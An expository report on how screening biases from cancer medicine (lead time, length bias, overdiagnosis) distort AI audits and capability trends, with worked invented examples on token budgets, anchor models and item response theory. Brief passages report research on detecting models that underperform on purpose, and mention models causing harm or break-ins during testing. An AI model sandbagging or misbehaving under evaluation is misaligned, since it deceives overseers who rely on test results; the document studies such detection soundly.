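New thyroid cancer diagnoses fell sharply after Korean doctors publicly criticised the screening in 2014, and deaths hadn't risen by 2015. But one year is too short to show that reducing screening was harmless, because this cancer usually kills slowly, if at all.

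Some evidence favours screening. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2018), in *Long-term survival of patients with thyroid cancer*, matched 1,065 patients whose cancers were found by screening with 1,065 who had gone to a doctor with symptoms. Over an average of 9.4 years, 12 of the screened patients died, compared with 44 of those with symptoms. The risk of death didn't differ significantly for early-stage cancers, but for advanced cancers it was 63% lower in the screened group. Jung and colleagues counted survival from diagnosis and couldn't entirely rule out lead-time or selection bias. Screening may have helped some patients with advanced cancer, but the national death counts show no sign of a large benefit.

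### Warning times for two AI models

These ideas apply to AI audits by analogy, and published work that draws this analogy is hard to find. Unlike tumours, which grow on their own, models change when developers update them, and developers can also withdraw them. AI also has no equivalent of a national register of deaths.

The closest work on AI is *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024), which presents a mathematical model of how long evaluators take to notice that an AI system has crossed a threshold on a single scale of danger. In the paper's illustration, danger rises by one unit per time step. The weaker of two sets of tests detects the crossing after an average of 1.5 steps, and the stronger set, with four times the detection rate, after an average of 0.5 steps.

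These averages leave out crossings that the tests never detect. When Bova and colleagues made testing sparse from just above the threshold, the weaker tests missed 40% of crossings instead of just under 10%. But their average delay fell from 1.5 steps to 1.27 because most of the late detections became misses. An evaluator's average delay is therefore misleading unless we also know how many crossings it missed.

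Suppose both models in the invented example have the same dangerous capability when their developers release them at month 0. The deep audit finds it in Model B at month 1, and the light audit finds it in Model A at month 5. Nobody acts on either report, and at month 8 someone uses each model to cause the same kind of incident.

| Invented example | Model A, light audit | Model B, deep audit |
|---|---|---|
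| Release to discovery | 5 months | 1 month |
| Discovery to incident | 3 months | 7 months |
| Release to incident | 8 months | 8 months |

Models A and B did equally badly when measured from release. A reader who looks only at the warning times will think Model B was safer because it went seven months without an incident after auditors found the problem, while someone who looks only at the discovery dates may think Model A was safer because it had a clean record for five months.

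#### When the extra months are worth something

An early warning is valuable if someone acts on it and the action works. Suppose a repair takes four months. Model B's developer would finish at month 5 and prevent the incident, while Model A's developer would finish at month 9, a month too late. If the repair took less than three months, both developers would prevent the incident, and if it took more than seven, neither would. The deep audit's four extra months of warning therefore prevent the incident only when the repair takes between three and seven months.

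Audits that detect a problem earlier can reduce users' exposure to it. If the repair takes two months, Model B's users would be exposed for three months and Model A's for seven. That difference matters to someone choosing between the products, but it comes from the audits, so it doesn't show that Model B was built more safely.

Early warnings can go unused, as allegedly happened with OpenAI's alert two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. Acting early can also fail to improve outcomes. Oke and colleagues describe a trial in which ovarian cancer screening cut the number of cancers first found at the latest stage by 25% but did not reduce deaths.

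The warning time also overstates what an audit contributed if others would soon have noticed the problem anyway. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026), which concerns hospital software that predicts medical emergencies, splits the warning time into two parts:

alert to event = alert to recognition by staff + recognition by staff to event

If user complaints would have alerted Model B's developer at month 2, the deep audit added one of the seven months of warning, and the developer would have had the other six without it.

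#### Choosing a common starting event

Medical trials avoid lead-time bias by counting time from the day they assign each person to a group, so the starting point doesn't depend on how or when a cancer is found. For AI models, the count can start at the end of training or at release. Readers can then compare how much harm each model had done by a given month, and how long its developer took to deploy a working fix.

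The choice between those events depends on the harm. Release is a natural start for harm to users or misuse by customers. But Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote on X that a capable misaligned model would already do harm during training or internal evaluations, Axios reported. The break-ins at Hugging Face and other companies happened during tests, so a clock that started at release could miss such harm. For this kind of harm, even the end of training may be too late, and the clock should start when the model first acts with tools.

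Without a common starting event, analysts can try to estimate the lead time and subtract it. *Evaluation of the Slovenian Breast Cancer Screening Programme* did this for each woman whose cancer a screening test had found, using her tumour's size, her screening history and a model of tumour growth. The median lead time was 1.23 years, but a quarter of the women had less than 0.48 years and another quarter had more than 2.53. AI researchers have no comparable model of how a hidden flaw becomes apparent, so they would do better to record the dates of training and release.

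### Flaws that last and flaws that nobody meets

Length bias matters for AI because developers keep updating their products. An audit on one day can find only the flaws present that day, so it is much more likely to find a flaw that lasts for a year than one that lasts for a week. Suppose updates introduce four week-long flaws and one year-long flaw every month. After the first year, an average day will have about twelve year-long flaws and one week-long flaw, so an audit that day would find mostly lasting flaws even though updates introduce four times as many short-lived ones.

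| Invented example | New per month | Each lasts | Present on one day | Present at some point in 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived flaws | 4 | 1 week | 1 | 13 |
| Lasting flaws | 1 | 12 months | 12 | 15 |

Short-lived flaws make up 80% of all the flaws that arise, but only 1 in 13 of those that a one-day audit could find. Auditors who tested the live product for three months could find nearly as many short-lived flaws as lasting ones. For each kind, the number of flaws present at some point during an audit is the number that arise per month multiplied by the sum of a flaw's lifetime and the audit's length in months. A longer audit therefore changes the mix of flaws as well as the total, but the extra time helps only if the auditors test the product as it changes. Both invented audits tested a fixed release version, so neither could find a flaw introduced by a later update.

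Length bias arises when problems last for different lengths of time, as software faults do. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025) reports that programmers fix many faults within a week, while others last for months or years.

Some flaws persist through model updates but change in size or form. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models from five providers decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. A year later, the same model, under the same identifier, had a significantly different pattern of bias. The successors of retired models had the same kind of bias, but its size and form differed. An old audit may therefore still be reasonable evidence that a kind of bias exists, but it is a poor guide to the bias's current size.

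*Estimating lead time and overdiagnosis in cancer screening programmes* counts a patient as overdiagnosed if the lead time is longer than the patient's remaining life. By analogy, an audit has overdiagnosed a flaw if the developer would have retired the model before any user encountered it. Suppose one prompt in 100 billion triggers a flaw, and the model will answer 1.2 billion prompts before it is retired. The chance that any user will encounter the flaw is about 1.2%.

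That calculation holds for accidents. But an attacker doesn't send random prompts and may search for this kind of weakness, so a flaw that ordinary users would never encounter can still be dangerous.

Auditors also can't easily tell which flaws would have stayed harmless. *PROBE* (2026) compares the bugs that AI coding agents find with the ones that maintainers of software projects fix, and reports that they differ. The agents' extra finds may still matter, because a bug that nobody has fixed may be unimportant, or nobody may have noticed it yet. The 2,445 bugs that maintainers of 17 projects fixed over 18 months are therefore only a lower bound on the number present at the start, and the data give no upper bound.

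Deep audits can make a model's problems look milder on average because they find more minor flaws. In the invented audits, 60% of Model A's flaws were minor, compared with 75% of Model B's. The difference resembles the rise in early-stage breast cancers, since the deep audit may have had more time to find minor flaws.

Deeper testing can also improve the averages of two groups of models by moving a model from one to the other. Suppose five models rated low-risk have 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9 incidents per million uses, and three rated high-risk have 12, 15 and 18. The averages are 3 and 15. A deeper audit moves the model with 9 incidents to the high-risk group, and the averages fall to 1.5 and 13.5. The average for all eight models is still 7.5, so readers can detect the effect by combining the groups.

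### Trends that depend on the token budget

Testing depth also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI measures progress in cybersecurity by the 80% time horizon of the best models at each date. In November 2025, it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months, counted from late 2024. AISI held the budget at 2.5 million tokens per task so that results would be comparable over time (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*).

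AISI later estimated the horizons at 50 million tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper than at 2.5 million tokens, and the best models' horizon was about 14 hours instead of 2. The 60% can't be applied to the 4.7-month figure because the two cover different periods. The 14-hour estimate is also less certain than the 2-hour one, because it extends the fitted curve beyond the tasks. When AISI described its task set in the earlier post, the longest task took an expert 12 hours and only six took 8 hours or more.

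A steeper trend and a higher starting point together can move the date of a danger threshold by many months. If progress is steady,

months until crossing = doubling time × log₂(threshold / current horizon)

Suppose the doubling time is 4 months at the smaller budget. A trend that is 60% steeper at the larger budget then has a doubling time of 4 / 1.6 = 2.5 months. The table uses these invented doubling times with AISI's horizons of 2 and 14 hours.

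| Danger threshold | Crossing date at 2.5 million tokens | Crossing date at 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 8 months from now | 2 months ago |
| 32 hours | 16 months from now | 3 months from now |

A government that relied on the smaller-budget results would think it had eight months to prepare for a threshold models had already crossed. Which column it should use depends on how much an attacker would spend.

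Mixing budgets in one trend is worse than using either consistently. With the same invented rates, the best model of a year ago had a horizon of 15 minutes at the smaller budget. An analyst who compared that with today's 14 hours at the larger budget would calculate a doubling time of about 2.1 months, which is faster than the true rate at either budget. The increase in testing would look like an acceleration in AI progress, much as more scanning looked like an epidemic of thyroid cancer.

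#### How far open models lag behind

The same problem affects the gap between closed models, which people can use only through the developer, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models had 4 to 7 months earlier. The lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare, because users can easily bypass the safeguards of a model they run themselves, as The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* notes.

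A larger budget could lengthen or shorten this lag. Suppose that at 2.5 million tokens, an open model has a 1-hour horizon and the best closed model has a 2-hour horizon. The lag is then one doubling, or 4 months.

| Invented example | Closed model | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | 2 hours | 1 hour | 4 months |
| 50 million, if the open model gains as much | 14 hours | 7 hours | 2.5 months |
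| 50 million, if the open model's horizon only doubles | 14 hours | 2 hours | 7 months |

Newer models have tended to gain more from extra tokens than older ones, but evaluators can't predict from this trend how much a new open model will gain. They have to run it at the larger budget to find out.

A lag in months also shrinks when the leading models improve faster, even if open models stay just as far behind in capability. A model with half the leading horizon is 8 months behind when the horizon doubles every 8 months, and 4.7 months behind when it doubles every 4.7 months. Reports of a narrowing lag should therefore also give the ratio of the open model's horizon to the leading model's.

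The length of a lag also depends on the event it is counted from. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to make the weights available by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and CAISI (the American government's AI testing centre). Those dates are only 11 days apart, but a company may use a closed model internally for months before releasing it, so a lag counted from the end of training could be much longer than one counted from release.

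### Re-testing and dating a threshold

The most direct way to correct for a change in testing depth is to rerun older models at the new depth. When AISI raised its budget to up to 50 million tokens and Irregular raised its to 1,000 turns, both tested models released before November 2025 alongside ones released that month. AISI reported that older and newer models both improved substantially, so comparing new models at the larger budget with old ones at the smaller budget would have exaggerated the progress.

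Re-testing with a larger budget has to repeat every run, including the successful ones. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of research on hacking tasks, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when researchers reran its failures with a budget of 10 million tokens. Some of that rise may have come from the second attempt rather than the larger budget.

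Older models may also become unavailable before anyone can re-test them. Facchini found that providers retire models at their own discretion, with zero to six months' notice. Evaluators who plan to change their methods should run the old models while they still can.

A model crossed a threshold at some point between its last negative test and its first positive one, so a report should give that interval, not just the date of the first positive test. If one developer's models crossed between March and August and another's between May and June, nobody can tell from those dates which crossed first.

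If the negative test missed the capability, the interval starts too late. Suppose Model A's developer had run a quick check at month 2 and found nothing, and the light audit then found the capability at month 5. The interval would run from month 2 to month 5, even though the capability had been there since month 0. The developer can check for this mistake by running the later, more thorough test on a saved copy of the month 2 version. If that copy tests positive, the month 2 negative was wrong and the interval must start earlier.

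Too few attempts can also produce a false negative. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, the second of AISI's two simulated cyberattacks, and it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 30% would fail five attempts in a row about 17% of the time.

### Harm per unit of use

Oke and colleagues recommend replacing survival rates with the number of late-stage cancers and deaths per head of population, because more screening increases the number of diagnoses but not the size of the population. The equivalent for AI is harm per unit of use, such as incidents per million sessions, because its denominator doesn't depend on how many flaws are found.

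Suppose Model A causes 6 serious incidents in 30 million sessions and Model B causes 9 in 90 million. Model B has more incidents but half the rate, 0.1 per million sessions compared with 0.2. There are still too few incidents to conclude that Model A is more harmful per session. If the models were equally harmful per session, Model A would have at least 6 of the 15 incidents about 15% of the time.

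The measure works better in medicine, because doctors record nearly every death, whereas the number of incidents an AI company reports depends on how hard it searches. Evaluators can reduce this problem by monitoring both models in the same way, or by counting only harms that would come to light without a search. They should also compare similar users, because an agent controlling a company's servers can do more harm than one asked for a recipe.

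Harm rates are least useful for rare disasters, because two models may both have caused none so far even though one is much more likely to cause one next year. For a capability that could do great damage in a single incident, evaluators have to rely on how long after release the developer had a working fix, and on whether that fix passes a repeat of the deep audit's test.

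## Putting results from different regimes on one scale

Evaluators can put results from two regimes on one scale only if the regimes have something in common. In education, this is usually a set of questions used in several versions of an exam, or a group of people who take more than one version. As *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out, few people could answer every question in a large collection, but AI models can, so they are well suited to linking tests.

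The two invented audits used the same tasks but tested different models, so the gap between 30% and 45% can't come from Model B having easier tasks. It could still come from the deeper testing.

### Re-weighting to one mix of tasks

The simplest adjustment applies when evaluators worked in similar conditions but used different mixes of tasks. Epidemiologists do something similar when they compare death rates in a town with mostly young residents and a town with mostly old ones. They calculate the rate each town would have if both had the same mix of ages, a method called direct standardisation. In the invented example below, one evaluator gave Model C mostly easy tasks and another gave Model D mostly hard ones.

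| Invented example | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Published score | Score on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 48 of 80 (60%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 50% | 35% |
| Model D | 21 of 30 (70%) | 14 of 70 (20%) | 35% | 45% |

Model C is 15 points ahead in the published scores, although Model D did better on both easy and hard tasks. If we give the two kinds of task equal weight, Model D leads by 10 points, and it would lead with any other mix applied to both models. If each model had been better at a different kind of task, the mix would have decided the ranking, so evaluators should base the mix on how people will use the models.

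Both evaluators need enough tasks of each kind for this to work. Model C attempted only 20 hard tasks, and the 95% interval for Model D's 10-point lead runs from about −3 to 23 points.

### Ability and difficulty

Sorting tasks into easy and hard is crude. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates a difficulty for every task and an ability for every test-taker. In its simplest form,

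chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, a 73% chance if its ability is one unit above the difficulty, and an 88% chance if it is two units above. The log-odds of success, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equals ability minus difficulty.

Suppose Model E solves half the tasks in set X, and Model F solves half the tasks in set Y. If the tasks within each set are equally hard, each model's ability matches the difficulty of its own set, but we don't know which set is harder. We can find out by testing a third model on both sets. If it solves 73% of X and 50% of Y, then Y is one unit harder, and Model F is one unit more able than Model E. We could also test Models E and F on the same tasks. If Model E solves 50% of them and Model F solves 73%,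 Model F is again one unit more able.

CAISI (2026) used this method to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, with data from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It controlled the token budgets and harness, and weighted five subject areas equally, which fixes the mix of subjects much as direct standardisation does. On CAISI's scale, a model's odds of success triple with every 200 extra points. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus would solve about 75% of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

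DeepSeek's own results had shown the two models to be roughly equal. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance and included tests that DeepSeek had not reported, some of them non-public. An estimate of ability therefore still depends on who chose the tasks.

#### When one number is too few

CAISI's version assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested that assumption on eight safety benchmarks and 192 models, and rejected it for all eight. They gave each task its own slope, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. CAISI chose the simpler version because it was easy to use and predicted results well. The two groups studied different kinds of task, so both choices may be reasonable.

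With a common scale, models don't all have to answer the same questions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten questions, chosen one at a time to suit the model, were enough to recover its score on several of the benchmarks they tested, at 1% to 3% of the usual cost.

But safety as a whole did not fit on one scale. A single ability explained 47% of the variation between models, while three abilities (strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and handling of "contextual harm") explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests on two of the benchmarks also tended to refuse more harmless ones on another. A single safety score would have to trade these off against each other, and the data can't determine how.

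The method can also flag some models that underperform on purpose, because a model that fails easy questions while passing hard ones has an improbable pattern of answers. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to hold back on selected questions, this check caught at least 80% of cases, with a false alarm rate of 10%. A model that holds back on every question looks less able, so catching it requires an earlier estimate of its ability.

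Exams have thousands of test-takers, but AI evaluators have at most a few hundred models, many of them closely related. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, ran 18,000 kinds of simulation to see how much this matters. The standard methods for fitting the theory's equations could become too slow for large benchmarks, and the faster methods could rank models unreliably when there were few models or their abilities were unevenly spread.

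### The Rosetta Stone paper and the Epoch index

Evaluators often publish only an overall score for each benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the method to such scores by treating each benchmark as if it were a single question with its own difficulty and slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Ho and colleagues fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. To keep enough overlap, they left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Many sets of numbers would fit the data equally well, because the predictions stay the same if you add the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or if you stretch the scale and shrink the slopes to match. To choose one set, they fixed the difficulty of the WinoGrande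 benchmark at 0 and its slope at 1.

On this scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. These capability scores were checked against METR's time horizons, which had not been used in the fit. The scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a continuously updated version of this work. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks and states that Google DeepMind funded the paper but has no rights over the index. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These scores only define the units, so the two models are not anchor models in the sense of models tested under two regimes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a 90% interval for every other model's position relative to these two.

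A benchmark's slope affects how much its expected score changes with each index point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

Ho and colleagues describe several limits of their approach:

- It reduces each model to one number, though models have specialities. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images.
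- It can overestimate the difficulty of new benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.
- It uses benchmark averages, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any information.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* adds that a model's index value can shift when new data arrive for other models, and that developers may report only their best scores. Epoch tries to limit this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers had optimised for particular benchmarks or reported them selectively. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that developers advertise. This difference equals less than three months of progress at the recent rate and could have been due to chance.

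The most serious limitation for comparing regimes is that the main equation has no term for who ran the test or how. Epoch runs its own tests with consistent setups, but the scores it collects from others generally come from inconsistent ones. When a model had several scores from different setups, Ho and colleagues used the highest. Suppose a generous harness raises a model's score from 50% to 60% on a benchmark of difficulty 145.4. On that benchmark alone, the model would gain about 2 index points if the benchmark were ARC-AGI and 5 if it were WeirdML, even though the model itself hadn't changed. Averaging over many benchmarks reduces such errors only if they don't all favour the same model.

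### What varies in a benchmark result

A mixed model is a statistical model (not an AI model) that separates several sources of variation. Benchmark results vary because AI models differ in ability, some questions are harder than others, and the same model may answer the same question differently on each trial. A mixed model treats the questions as a random sample from a larger class and estimates how much their difficulty varies. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends this approach for benchmarks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), of which CAISI is part, published the report as NIST AI 800-3.

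The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on all questions of that kind. Evaluators often confuse the two.

Suppose a model always solves 50 of 100 tasks and never solves the others. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%, and further trials would add nothing. But it might have solved more or fewer of a different 100 tasks, so the 95% interval for its generalised accuracy is about 40% to 60%. As with attack success rates, more trials can't make up for having too few tasks. If the model instead had an even chance of solving each task, ten trials per task would narrow both intervals to about 47% to 53%.

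Keller and colleagues analysed 22 leading models on three benchmarks. Evaluators commonly calculate the average score's margin of error as if each question were an independent observation. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, this gives margins that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. The margins are valid for generalised accuracy, but evaluators can narrow them by running more trials per question. The mixed model narrowed them further, but it relies on additional assumptions about the data. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, so a claim that one model is better may hold for the test but not for the wider class of tasks.

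The tested models averaged about 83% on two parts of the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about tables and the other with logical arguments. On the table problems, answers to the same question were more consistent, but performance varied more between questions. Evaluators who want a more precise result on the table problems would gain more from adding questions than from repeating the same ones.

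On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Evaluators who sort tasks by difficulty for direct standardisation should therefore use other models' success rates instead of human labels.

Using the same tasks for both models makes a comparison more precise, because hard tasks lower both scores. At the shared token budget, Model A solved 30 of 100 tasks and Model B solved 28. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of this two-point gap is 6.4 points. Pairing the results by task reduces it to 3.2 points if Model A alone solved 6 tasks, Model B alone solved 4, and they had the same result on the other 90. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends this pairing to any number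 of models and corrects for the many pairs of models that a ranking compares at once.

### Adding a term for the evaluator

An analyst can extend the same equation to allow for differences between evaluators:

log-odds of success = model's ability − task's difficulty + evaluator's effect

*Dual Optimal* (2026) applies a similar approach to judges who score chatbots' answers. The same judges score the same material throughout, so the analysis can separate the effect of a strict judge from that of a weak answer.

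The results of the two invented audits can't be put on one scale this way because each model had a different evaluator, which also rules out detection-controlled estimation. A score of 30% has log-odds of −0.85 and 45% has −0.20, so the gap is 0.65. Model B could be 0.65 units more able, with the deep audit having no effect. The models could also be equally able, with the deep audit adding 0.65. Or the deep audit could have added 1.65, with Model B one unit less able. These explanations predict exactly the same results, however many tasks the audits share.

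Evaluators can put results from two regimes on one scale by testing at least one model under both. The link can also be indirect. If one evaluator shares a model with a second, and the second shares a different model with a third, an analyst can compare the first evaluator's results with the third's. But each link adds error. If the two links have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.3, the comparison has a standard error of 0.42.

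One term per evaluator may still be too few, because an evaluator's setup can affect some benchmarks more than others. CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, harness and token budgets. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), scores on the mathematics benchmarks were 5–10% lower without an answer format recommended by the developer. Yet CAISI reproduced the developers' figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on GPQA-Diamond, so an adjustment calculated from that benchmark would have missed the difference on SWE-bench Verified.

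### Adjusting Model A's score with an anchor model

Logs of Model B's runs are enough to compare the two models at 2.5 million tokens, where Model A leads by 30% to 28%. An anchor model helps estimate how Model A would have done in the deep audit. Without further assumptions, Model A's score there could be anything from 30% to 100%, by the same worst-case reasoning as for missing results.

Suppose an anchor model scores 40% under the light regime and 52% under the deep one. Its log-odds rise from −0.41 to 0.08, a gain of 0.49. Adding 0.49 to Model A's −0.85 gives −0.36, or 41%. Model A's adjusted score would then be lower than Model B's 45%.

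In Model B's own log, the score rose from 28% to 45% as the budget grew, which suggests a larger gain of 0.74 in log-odds. If Model A gained as much, it would reach 47% and be ahead of Model B.

| Invented example: Model A's gain in log-odds | Model A in the deep audit | Model B in the deep audit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 45% |
| 0.49, like the anchor | 41% | 45% |
| 0.65, the break-even point | 45% | 45% |
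| 0.74, like Model B | 47% | 45% |

The ranking therefore depends on whether Model A would have gained about a third more than the anchor. Adjusting with an anchor assumes that every model gains equally from the more thorough regime. Economists make a similar assumption, called parallel trends, when they use one region to estimate what would have happened in another without a new policy. Evaluators can check the assumption for Model A only by running that model under the deep regime, which would make the anchor unnecessary. Anchors are useful when the model is no longer available, or when a few anchors can link many models.

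Chance adds to the uncertainty. If the set has 100 tasks, and in the deep audit the anchor solved 12 more than before while still solving all the earlier ones, the 95% interval for its gain is about 6 to 18 points. Even if the models gain equally, Model A's adjusted score could be anywhere from 35% to 47%, not counting chance variation in its original 30%.

#### Do models gain equally?

Newer models tend to gain more from a larger token budget, so an anchor older than Model A would probably make the adjustment too small.

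In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) tested the equal-gain assumption on a different change of regime. METR had measured seven models' time horizons with both the old and the new version of its task set and software. If the change had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, a line through the results on a logarithmic scale would have a slope of 1. Costa found a slope of 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). At that slope, a twofold difference between two models' horizons on the old version would become a 2.3-fold difference on the new one.

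The interval only just excludes 1, and Costa's simple method does not fully account for the uncertainty in the horizons. METR also changed its tasks, so the result doesn't measure the effect of a larger budget. Still, it is a real case in which adding the same correction to every model would probably have been wrong.

Whether gains are equal also depends on the scale. When Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU with their scores on a harder successor, MMLU-Pro, the slope was 0.98 in log-odds but 1.31 in percentage points. The choice hardly matters in the invented example, where adding the anchor's 12 points to Model A's 30% gives 42% and the log-odds adjustment gives 41%. For a model that scored 90%, adding 12 points would give an impossible 102%, whereas the log-odds adjustment gives 94%. Log-odds avoid impossible scores, but the gains may still be unequal on that scale.

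### Choosing anchors and reporting the range

Evaluators should choose anchors released at about the same time as the models they want to compare, since older models may gain less. The anchors should also come from different developers, because models from one company may share a feature, such as training with compaction, that makes them all respond to a harness in the same way.

An anchor's score should be well away from 0% and 100% under both regimes, because a model that solves almost everything has no room to show a gain. The Epoch index applies a similar rule and includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) also advises against using the strongest or weakest model as an anchor, though it concerns a different kind of test, in which a judge compares each model's answers with one anchor's. Together,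 the anchors should cover the range of abilities that evaluators want to compare. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) warns that a scale calibrated on a panel of models is imprecise for models outside the panel's range.

With one anchor, evaluators can't see whether gains vary between models. Suppose they test five recent models under both regimes, including the original anchor, and find gains of 0.35, 0.49, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. The average is 0.59, which would put Model A at 44%. The 95% interval for the average gain gives Model A a range of 38% to 49%, but this covers only the uncertainty in the average, and Model A's own gain may differ from the average. If gains follow a normal distribution and Model A resembles the anchors, the 95% range for its score is 31% to 57%. Evaluators should publish this wider range.

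With five anchors, evaluators can detect large differences in gains but can't establish that gains are equal. Costa calculates that the seven-model link between METR's two versions could reliably detect only slopes that differ from 1 by about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models with a similar spread of scores, or fewer if evaluators chose models with a wider spread.

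A report should include each anchor's scores under both regimes, so readers can see how much the gains differ. It should also give the gain at which the ranking would change. In this example, Model A would overtake Model B with any gain above 0.65, and two of the five anchors gained more than that. The auditors could report that Model A would probably have scored between 31% and 57% in the deep audit, compared with 45% for Model B, and that they can't tell which model would have done better.

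## Designing evaluations whose results can be compared

The attempts to rank Model A and Model B kept failing because the auditors had not collected information they could have collected, such as how many flaws the light audit had missed. Evaluators can avoid most of these gaps by agreeing on a design before they start testing.

### What to settle before testing starts

| Element of the design | What it later allows | Main cost |
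|---|---|---|
| Core test with the same tasks, harness, scoring and budget for every model | A direct comparison with a margin of error | Understates models that the setup doesn't suit |
| Separate strongest-effort test | An estimate of what a well-equipped user could achieve | Skilled staff, whose skill affects the result |
| Anchor models, re-run every round | Links between rounds and between evaluators | Several extra models to test each time |
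| A budget large enough for the curve to flatten, or a statement that it didn't | Telling a limit of ability from a lower bound | Each doubling of the budget can double the bill |
| Planted flaws | An estimate of how many flaws the auditors missed | Altered copies of the model, which the developer has to help make |
| Logs of every task and attempt | Matching budgets and attempts, rechecking the judge, removing successes that came from cheating | Storage, and security for dangerous outputs |
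| A plan registered beforehand | Counting missing results and limiting their possible effect | Time, and less freedom to improvise |
| A right to publish | Results that don't depend on whether the developer likes them | Some developers may refuse access |

The core test compares models under controlled conditions. In the strongest-effort test, skilled testers adapt the setup to each model, spending no more than the same set number of hours on each. A report should give both results, because the core test can understate what a model can do, and the strongest-effort result depends partly on the testers.

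The number of tasks in the core test should depend on the smallest gap that matters. In the invented audits, the two models had different results on 10 of 100 tasks at the shared budget. If that share holds in a larger set, the auditors would need about 300 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points, and almost 2,000 for a gap of 2 points, the size of Model A's lead. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends doing this calculation, called a power analysis, where possible.

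Writing 300 hard tasks that a computer can score reliably would probably cost much more than running them. At AISI's average of about $10 for a cybersecurity run with a limit of 50 million tokens, one run on each task would cost about $3,000 per model, and five anchor models would add $15,000. By comparison, even the lowest AI Assurance Level costs several hundred thousand dollars.

Testers who adapt a setup to a model can fit it too closely to the tasks they practised on. As a starting point, the network advises using two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, and not looking at the final group until tuning is over. With 100 tasks, the final group could have as few as 20, and a model that solved 10 of them would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 72% for its success rate. The percentages are a rule of thumb, so evaluators with many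 tasks can tune on a smaller share.

#### Checking that a curve is flat

AISI's threshold for a flat curve is 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points per doubling. The auditors can't measure a rise that small with 100 tasks, because each extra success adds a whole point. If a model solves no new tasks in the final doubling of its budget, the true rise could still be as much as 3 points per doubling by the rule of three, or about 10 points per tenfold increase.

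A longer stretch of the curve gives better evidence of whether it has flattened. If the model solves no new tasks between 5 million and 50 million tokens, the true rise over that tenfold increase is probably no more than 3 points. Testing on more tasks would lower that limit further. Auditors who can't show that the curve has flattened should report the score as a lower bound, along with the gain over the last tenfold increase in tokens.

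#### Planting enough flaws

With the 20 flaws planted in the earlier example, the light audit's detection rate could be anywhere from 9% to 49%, so the 10 real flaws it found would imply a total of 20 to 115. If 80 flaws were planted and the audit found 20, the detection rate would narrow to about 16% to 36%, and the implied total to about 28 to 63.

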